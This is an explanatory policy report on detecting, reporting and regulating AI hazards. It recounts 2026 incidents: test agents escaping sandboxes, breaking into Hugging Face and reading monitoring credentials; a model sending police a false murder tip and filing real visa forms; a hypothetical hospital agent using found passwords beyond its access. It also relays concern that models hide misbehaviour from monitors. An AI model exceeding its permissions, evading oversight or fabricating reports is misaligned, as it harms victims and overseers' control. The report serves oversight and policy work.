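# Detecting AI hazards early: monitoring, incident reporting and fast rule-making when companies set the release dates

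## Hazards, incidents and who learns of them first

Early detection of AI hazards means finding dangerous properties of artificial intelligence systems while there is still time to act on them. People test a system before use, monitor it in use, report what goes wrong, investigate the reports and change the rules. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have worked this way for decades. In AI the effort centres on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks from writing text to operating a computer, and above all on frontier models, the most capable of them. US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The few companies that train these models also decide when to start using and selling them. Governments usually hear of a new hazard afterwards. Since September 2025 California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require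 large developers to report certain dangerous events, and the European Union has its own reporting requirements.

### From hazard to harm

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent to reorder supplies. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself, and the hospital has given this one access only to the ordering system. But during training, the model developed a tendency to search nearby files for a working password when a system denies it access. That tendency is a hazard, a property of an AI system or its use that could cause harm, whether or not harm has happened. The hazard existed before the model left the developer, and it is present even on days when the agent only orders gloves.

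One night the ordering system is down. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old spreadsheet and tries it on the patient-records system. The login fails because the password expired the week before. This is a near miss, an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. Some months later the agent tries the same thing and gets in with a password that still works. This is an incident because the agent has crossed a limit the hospital set, and it would be one even if the agent had logged straight out. But the agent stays logged in and merges some patient files that look like duplicates. An allergy note disappears, and a nurse gives a patient a drug she cannot tolerate. The patient's reaction is the harm, a term that also covers damage to property, infrastructure, the environment or people's rights.

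The earlier someone stops this chain of events, the less harm it does, but the early events are also the hardest to see. The near miss left one failed login in a log that nobody had a reason to read. The nurse and the patient can see the harm, but neither has any reason to suspect the software that orders the gloves.

Other writers define these terms differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat a hazard as a condition of the system, like this report, but they count both near misses and harmful events as incidents. They noted that as of July 2025 the field had no consensus definition. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts potential harm under "hazard". An OECD hazard can also be an event. The definition of a serious hazard, as the British trade association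 techUK reproduces it, covers events and circumstances that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. So the failed login at the hospital is an incident for Wei and Heim, a hazard for the OECD and a near miss in the terms used here. Anyone comparing two counts of "AI incidents" has to check first which definition each uses. Each reporting law has its own, narrower definition.

### The life of a model and who can watch it

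The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare. It divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating the finished product. Changing this division slightly, so that testing and internal use are separate stages, makes it clearer who sees what.

| Stage | What the developer does | Who can observe the model |
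|---|---|---|
| Training | Builds a base model from enormous amounts of data over weeks or months, then refines it | The developer |
| Internal testing | Checks for abilities and dangerous behaviour, often in alternation with more training | The developer, plus any government testers or outside evaluators it lets in |
| Internal use | Puts the model to work on its own code, research and data | The developer's staff; some regulators get periodic summaries |
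| Release | Makes the model available to customers or the public | Customers, researchers, journalists and rivals; injured third parties see the effects |
| Updates | Retrains the model, connects new tools, changes safeguards | The developer knows what changed; everyone else sees only different behaviour |

Internal use is the stage outsiders most easily overlook. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal systems differ from the ones customers get. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request. An internal system may have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch new training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. It also has no fixed versions, since nobody outside needs it to stay the same, and staff can gradually come to rely on an experimental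 system every day without any moment that counts as its deployment. The developer may therefore be running its most capable model with the fewest safeguards and the widest permissions while nobody outside can see it.

After a model is released, users complain about its faults, and researchers, reporters and competitors look for more. What they find reaches regulators whether or not the developer discloses anything. Some hazards appear only after release. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so the scores would not have revealed the problem.

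But each of these new observers has only part of the information. The hospital has its own logs but doesn't know how the developer trained the model. The patient didn't choose the agent and couldn't name the company behind it. Wei and Heim compare this to farm pesticides, where the people harmed may be consumers far down the supply chain, and US reports come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments. They expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly scattered. The developer's information advantage is largest before release and afterwards depends on whether anyone tells it what happened.

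### What the developer knows and why it may not tell

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this stays undisclosed, and that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also see incidents across many users. For example, if fifty hospitals each had a single failed login, only the developer would be in a position to see all fifty.

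Whatever anyone knows about a model before its release, the developer almost certainly knew first. Even so, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will do, and their tests miss things.

Developers have some legitimate reasons for keeping quiet. A description of a weakness can help an attacker, and training details are trade secrets that are expensive to develop. Kwon and Casper take seriously the concern that information given to a government will reach competitors through a security breach or a public-records law. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, but also weigh the risks of disclosing each.

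Other reasons are less respectable. A company can lose customers if it delays a release for more tests, while much of the harm from a faulty model falls on people who are not its customers. The developer loses nothing from the allergic patient's injury unless somebody traces it back to the model, and a candid report is the easiest way to trace it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value when companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to rivals. It concludes that mandatory reporting should be narrow and that near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels. The Forum's members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the fear it describes is real enough.

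In March 2025 the Forum's member firms also agreed to share information with one another on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted the scheme. In May 2026 the Forum was still planning to "explore" sharing with governments, so a competitor may learn of a hazard before any public official does.

Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator cannot simply demand the information. An official must know which company to ask and what to ask for, and lacks both facts when a model is used only inside the company. New York's law partly solves this by requiring large developers to register, but registration does not reveal which models they run internally. Kwon and Casper add that other industries have solved the problem: US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data, and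 drug companies submit their trial plans before they test on people. These examples show that secrecy is a policy choice. It is less clear that the same remedies would work fully for AI, because a reactor inspector knows which measurements matter, while people are still working out what to measure in a model that changes from week to week.

### The organisations that recur

Most of what outsiders learn about AI hazards and incidents comes through a few bodies. The first has an odd name because of a change in official terminology. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the US federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

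- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, assesses the safety of new models for the US Commerce Department; according to ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research.
- The UK AI Security Institute is its British counterpart, with a budget about eight times as large.
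- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises how developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives incident reports and confidential summaries of internal-use risks under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53.
- New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has opened registration for large developers, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and will oversee incident reporting when that act takes effect on January 1, 2027.
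- METR is a non-profit research group that measures what frontier models can do on their own, with no legal powers and only the access that developers grant it.

These institutions are small for the job they have to do. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

### Collingridge's dilemma, the pacing problem and the evidence dilemma

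In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know the effects are coming while they can still change the technology. His dilemma is that these two conditions rarely hold together. Early on, a society could change course but does not know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In the hospital case, the developer could perhaps have removed the password tendency with another round of training, but once a thousand hospitals have reorganised their purchasing around the agent, switching it off would leave them short of supplies.

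People often cite Collingridge's dilemma as a reason to give up. Genus and Stirling argue that they cite him more than they read him, since much of his work was about ways out. He wanted societies to prefer technologies they can correct, keep alternatives available, design for tolerance of error and manage how entrenched a technology becomes. A hospital follows this advice when it keeps a working manual ordering process.

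Collingridge's dilemma also needs amending for frontier AI. Collingridge was writing about things that society as a whole did not yet know, but the developer of a frontier model may know of a hazard while the government does not. The government can learn of such hazards through reporting, but finding hazards that nobody knows about requires better tests and monitoring.

The "pacing problem" is that law changes more slowly than technology. The phrase comes from a project at Arizona State University that led to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The argument is that technologies accelerate while legislatures stall, agencies take longer to write rules and courts remain slow, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, compares a regulation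 to a snapshot of something already moving out of the frame. He rejects the idea that society should just get used to the gap, because lawmakers and judges who misunderstand the facts cannot apply even good principles well.

The 10^26 threshold is one such snapshot. It measures only the computation used in training, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers now get large improvements by letting a finished model compute for longer while it answers. Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within three months of SB 53 becoming law in California. But the act takes another year to come into force, and Bengio and colleagues say the best systems are improving significantly from month to month.

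The current version of these worries is the "evidence dilemma". Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI changes so fast that a government which responds too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. Collingridge feared that the technology would become entrenched, but the evidence dilemma adds that rules can become entrenched too, which is a reason to make early rules easy to revise.

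Ziosi and colleagues think SB 53 could ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later policy can use. The law leaves companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do it, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and relies on public bodies to verify the disclosures. (By publication, one of the report's own writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, though another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services.) So far, the verification is less developed than the disclosure. The California and New York laws both require summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that would let an official check whether a summary is accurate.

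## How long detection and response took in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers were not always the first to notice what their own models had done. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Hugging Face detected the intrusion after about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to work out that its own agents were responsible, though some of its staff had seen related behaviour in May. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice that one of its models had sent the police a false murder tip.

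### The stages between an event and a new rule

The path from an event to a change in the rules has eight stages: occurrence, detection, attribution to a particular system, notice to those affected, notice to government, publication, investigation and official response. The stages can overlap or come in a different order, and some may never happen.

The length of a delay depends on where the count starts. In the hospital case, it could start at the failed login, at the successful login months later or at the patient's reaction. The intervals below start when an agent first got into, or sent something to, a system outside the developer's control. Anything earlier counts as a warning sign. An incident can last for days or months, in which case early detection would shorten it.

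Detection can take a long time because nobody reads the records. In a case described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, for tests in which its model Claude might have reached the open internet. It found three break-ins at outside organisations, which it disclosed on July 30, but the search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's own files for seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

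Detection is also delayed when someone sees the evidence but misjudges it, or understands it but doesn't tell the person who could act. These delays are harder to fix by collecting more data.

Attribution is slow because the evidence is usually split between the victim of a break-in and the model's developer. The victim sees commands and network addresses but can't tell which model they came from. The developer has the model's transcripts but may not know that anyone has been attacked.

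A developer can't notify the people affected until it knows who they are, and a long investigation keeps identifying more of them. It may also delay telling the government while it works out which agency to notify and whether any law requires it to. A victim can go to the police immediately but may be unable to identify the source of the harm.

Publication may have to wait until the weakness is fixed, and a company may still withhold details after that. Anthropic left the names of the organisations involved out of *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems.

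Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried using leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), finished in hours what would usually take days. A smaller organisation without such a model could have taken much longer.

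The official response comes last and depends on politics as much as on evidence. Officials need an institution with the authority to act, and they may already have been preparing a measure for other reasons.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, is the fullest record of the July intrusion. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' full capabilities. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a more restricted version, also took part. The agents left the isolated test environment they were supposed to stay in and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

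OpenAI had at least three earlier chances to detect the problem. Around May 26 an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents in separate runs left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on July 4 the agents overloaded the internal server that held the board, and the next day responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8.

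In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. One team had seen it in May and the responders had seen it in June, but apparently neither finding reached the people who decided to restart the tests. The May observation does not count as detection under the definition of detection delay used here, because nobody able to act had recognised the problem. The June alert is harder to classify, because the on-call staff could have had the run stopped and knew a good deal about what the agents were doing, but misjudged the event.

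The June responders had already sorted through the alerts and found the right test and the right server, although such signals are harder to pick out at the time than afterwards because a large laboratory gets many alerts that come to nothing. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. There may also have been earlier warnings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, a public record of the case, includes a New York Times report that two employees had raised security concerns with top executives months earlier, and that the executives ignored them.

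The break-in took place over a weekend. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, an agent obtained internal data from one of Hugging Face's servers. By Monday, agents had run their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to extracts that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a discussion on the forum Tildes. The company estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, which fits OpenAI's dates.

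Hugging Face found the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its disclosure on Thursday, July 16, gave the time of detection only as "earlier this week", which points to July 13. The company also said that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

By then Hugging Face had told the public and law enforcement about the attack, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was behind it. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

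At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Agents were breaking into those systems too, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

OpenAI linked the incident to Hugging Face on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own clean-up and had found an OpenAI server name in its evidence. Early press coverage placed the discovery a day or two sooner. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI employees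 began seeing signs of an escape over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI's later report is compatible with this, but shows that nobody had yet linked the signs to Hugging Face.

In its public acknowledgement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That is a fair description of events on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had caught the intrusion about six days before OpenAI's alert and had published it three days before. The two companies needed each other's records to be confident they were looking at the same attack.

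Stopping the model took longer than identifying it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23. It halted all training and use of the main model on July 25, then found and shut down one more version on July 29. Other victims found out about the incident later than Hugging Face did. On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would continue notifying the services' owners.

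It is less clear what the government learned and when. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16, but it could not have named OpenAI in that report. The timeline at the end of OpenAI's technical report covers technical events and gives no date for telling any agency. The FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked in late July.

The investigation continued for five weeks after the acknowledgement. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the models' behaviour. The researchers concentrated on July 7 to 13, and their remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training. The account of how OpenAI missed the warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

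| Stage | Event | Date in 2026 | Days from start of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | About May 26 | 46 before |
| Warning | OpenAI responders investigate an alert and let the test continue | June 27 | 14 before |
| Warning | OpenAI finds its internal server compromised | July 5 | 6 before |
| Occurrence | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | July 11 | 0 |
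| Detection | Hugging Face finds the intrusion | About July 13 | 2 |
| Notice to government | Hugging Face reports to law enforcement | By July 16 | 5 at most |
| Publication | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | July 16 | 5 |
| Detection | OpenAI gets an alert about its own network | July 19 | 8 |
| Attribution and notice | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | July 20 | 9 |
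| Publication | OpenAI acknowledges responsibility | July 21 | 10 |
| Investigation | OpenAI publishes its technical report | August 26 | 46 |
| Official response | White House accord | September 29 | 80 |
| Official response | Federal guidance on incidents in training and testing | October 16 | 97 |

Attribution was the slowest stage up to the day OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, taking about seven days from Hugging Face's detection. OpenAI's public acknowledgement came ten days after the break-in, which was quick compared with the year's other cases. But the victim was a technology company with its own AI-based detection, and the attack was large enough to trigger it. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the observation in May to understand what its agents were doing.

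### The police tip, the visa forms and the Medicare portal

On July 18, during an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

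The police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, which prevented any harm to the investigation. It also meant that no detective would call the sender and begin to question whether a person had written the tip. Anthropic noticed only in late September, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It told the police on October 7, according to a department statement reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and published its own account two days later.

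The notice came 81 days after the tip. Detection took about ten weeks, and the remaining week or two passed between discovery and notice. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an event, however strict, could have shortened only that last week or two.

The visa applications went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the model used the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August. Anthropic's reviewers found them later while reading transcripts, and the company notified US officials in early October. The State Department had not processed any of the applications.

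Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its models' break-ins. That seems right for each filing taken alone. But the single application in May, which did little harm, was also a warning. If someone had recognised it within a few weeks, Anthropic could have changed the test before the model filed the other 19.

The Medicare case has the fewest dates. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, nine to seventeen weeks later. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". It is unclear from these dates whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or noticed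 it and was slow to tell anyone. Slow detection would call for better monitoring, and slow disclosure for a firmer duty to notify.

| Incident | Who detected it | First event to government notice | Longest stage before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI separately | 5 days at most, without the source | Attribution, about 7 days |
| Philadelphia police tip | Anthropic | 81 days | Detection, about 10 weeks |
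| Visa applications | Anthropic | More than 4 months | Detection, from May until at least August |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | 9 to 17 weeks | Detection or notice; the dates do not separate them |

The two government offices in the Anthropic cases received the evidence as soon as the model submitted it. But people send false tips and half-finished visa forms every day, so neither office had much reason to suspect an AI model. The attack on Hugging Face was easier to notice. This suggests that recipients will tend to catch the conspicuous incidents, and that detecting the rest depends on developers reading their own transcripts. Four cases are too few to establish this, and the sample is biased because the table can't include incidents that nobody has detected.

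Disclosures clustered between July and October, probably in part because developers were searching for incidents themselves. Anthropic, for example, found the January break-in by going back through old records. A rise in disclosed incidents can therefore mean that models are misbehaving more, that companies are looking harder, or both.

### From the incidents to official action

In the last week of August, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In Congress, Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up to an August 10 letter about Anthropic's break-ins. The office asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing firm Irregular had noticed anything odd before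 July 23, a question the company had not answered. It also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. These officials were still trying to establish the facts, and none of their actions changed a rule.

Some kind of federal arrangement with AI companies was already on its way before the Hugging Face intrusion, which weakens the link between the intrusion and the White House accord of September 29. An executive order in June had directed the administration to draw up a voluntary framework for advanced AI together with developers. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reported at the end of July that the framework was due that weekend. The intrusion may have changed the arrangement's terms or urgency, but the dates alone can't show that.

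There is better circumstantial evidence that an incident prompted the guidance of October 16. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly issued this guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which is where the Hugging Face intrusion began. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits or oversight its operator set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. OpenAI's agents in July fit this definition closely, and Hoefer points out that the model that filed the visa forms does too. The three agencies are unlikely to have written the guidance in the week after Anthropic's October disclosures, so the events of the summer are a more plausible influence. However, the close match in subject does not prove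 that one incident caused the guidance.

The visa applications provide the clearest evidence of an incident prompting a government response. In early October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that a State Department spokesman said the visa applications had spurred this first "action". The department had received the applications, so it had some reason to stress their importance, but it was also in a position to know. Officials acted within days of hearing from Anthropic, but more than four months after the first application.

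## Why company release schedules set the pace for regulators

The company that trains a frontier model also chooses its release date, and much of what regulators learn and do depends on that date. Five mechanisms could explain this. Many legal duties begin at release. Developers fit their safety assessments in before a launch date. Some harms become visible only when many people use a model. A company that delays a release falls behind rivals and may disappoint its investors. Laws take effect on fixed dates, while models change every few months. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit any of these mechanisms well, because most of the harmful activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

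### Legal duties that begin at release

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer's launch date is also its deadline for publishing a transparency report. The statute, which Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces, applies this deadline to new frontier models and to substantially changed versions of old ones. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Since it may publish all this at launch, the law gives officials no time to read the report before customers have the product.

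The company also has some say over whether a launch requires a new report. Each large developer has to publish a safety framework, which explains how it decides when a changed model needs a new report. A developer that improves a model in many small steps could act in good faith and still never reach its own threshold.

Under SB 53, a company's launch plans determine when the public gets a report on a model, but some other deadlines do not depend on release. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies to the office in writing.

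### Testing against a launch date

Once a company has settled on a launch date, its safety assessments have to fit into the time left. Evidence on how much time that is remains sparse. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025, according to a copy of its report in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap ruled out large experiments. These testers have an interest in getting more access, and one dated case plus a few anonymous ones don't establish a trend. OpenAI's own staff had longer with GPT-5.6, and the company reported spending "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model's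 safeguards and repairing them before launch.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan thought this explained the short testing windows. If so, the launch date may not be the main cause, and a legal right to a fixed period of access would help testers even if companies kept releasing models just as often.

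Some questions would remain open even with more time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worried that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring rather than to stop misbehaving. METR concluded that no traditional pre-release evaluation could rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

The best evidence for the deadline problem comes from the developer Anthropic. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk of someone using them to make a weapon was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high either, so Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial. Anthropic (2026) explained that the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the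 time they finish.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a six-month trial would outlast two releases. The dated list of evaluations accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives a rough guide to OpenAI's pace. It lists GPT-4.5 in February 2025, o3 and o4-mini in April, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, with gaps of about 7, 16 and 15 weeks. These are the dates of METR's reports, which don't always match the release dates. METR also doesn't report on every model, so the true gaps are probably shorter.

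### Harms that appear only in wide use

Tests can miss rare faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, a developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. After release, ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases a day. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a framework for responding to incidents after release, partly because some catastrophic risks may emerge only then.

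Here the release date matters even to a regulator who can read all the developer's files, because nobody has the evidence yet. But a company can release a model gradually. If it first gave the model to 10,000 people who each held ten conversations a day, the same fault would appear about once every ten days, which is enough to find it within a month or two, provided someone recognises the bad advice and reports it. A regulator that can't choose the release date might still influence how quickly the number of users grows.

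### Rivals, investors and the price of waiting

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release similar models, and each can test at length or only briefly. The numbers in this table are invented. They represent everything a company itself cares about, such as sales, reputation and investor confidence, but not harm to anyone else.

| | B tests long | B tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests long** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 12 |
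| **A tests briefly** | A gets 12, B gets 6 | A gets 7, B gets 7 |

If B tests long, A gets 10 by doing the same and 12 by testing briefly, because it reaches customers first. If B tests briefly, A gets 6 by testing long and 7 by testing briefly. A does better by testing briefly whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both test briefly and get 7, although both would prefer 10. An informal promise to test long wouldn't help much, because each company would gain 2 by breaking it while the other kept it.

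If a regulator can enforce a common minimum testing period that makes both companies test long, each gets 10 and neither loses customers to the other. If it fines brief testing instead, the fine has to exceed 2, the most a company can gain by cutting its tests short. A regulator that catches only one offender in ten would need a fine of more than 20. The minimum also has to cover every serious competitor, since a third company that isn't covered could test briefly and take customers from both.

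The result depends on the payoffs. If rushing ahead of a careful rival were worth 9 instead of 12, a company that expected its rival to test long would also test long. Repetition matters too, because the companies compete again at the next release. If B responds to a rushed launch by testing briefly from then on, A gains 2 once and loses 3 at every later release. That should deter A if it expects many more releases, but it won't if B can't see how long A tested or if A believes this one release will decide the race.

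Anthropic gave much the same reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, from 2023, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

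Anthropic retained some conditional commitments. It will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could greatly accelerate research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Other commitments apply when it is confident that other developers are taking comparable precautions. In the two-company example, these amount to an offer to test for a long time if B does the same.

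This is good evidence that developers think about the dilemma, but weaker evidence that it had already made models less safe, because Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In May 2025 the company had introduced stricter safeguards on its own, at what it considered a reasonable cost. It also changed its policy because its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous and it saw little interest in safety from the federal government. The announcement did not mention investors, whose influence is harder to trace.

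The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. That last view goes too far, since Anthropic did carry out part of its policy. But a regulator can't build a timetable around a pause that the company can cancel by publishing a new version of its policy.

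OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 also fits the example. It paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had better security, and complained that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. A year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53. A company that already pays for such monitoring has an obvious interest in making its rivals pay for it too.

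Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the proposal could become a "moat" protecting established developers from newcomers, but also thought advanced models may need the protections. When all developers must meet the same minimum standard, careful companies are no longer at a disadvantage, but the same compliance team costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue. SB 53 reduces this problem by placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

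### Fixed laws and changing models

METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a legislature takes 18 months to pass a rule and bring it into force, the time horizon doubles five times, a 32-fold increase. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after signature, which is long enough for a tenfold increase.

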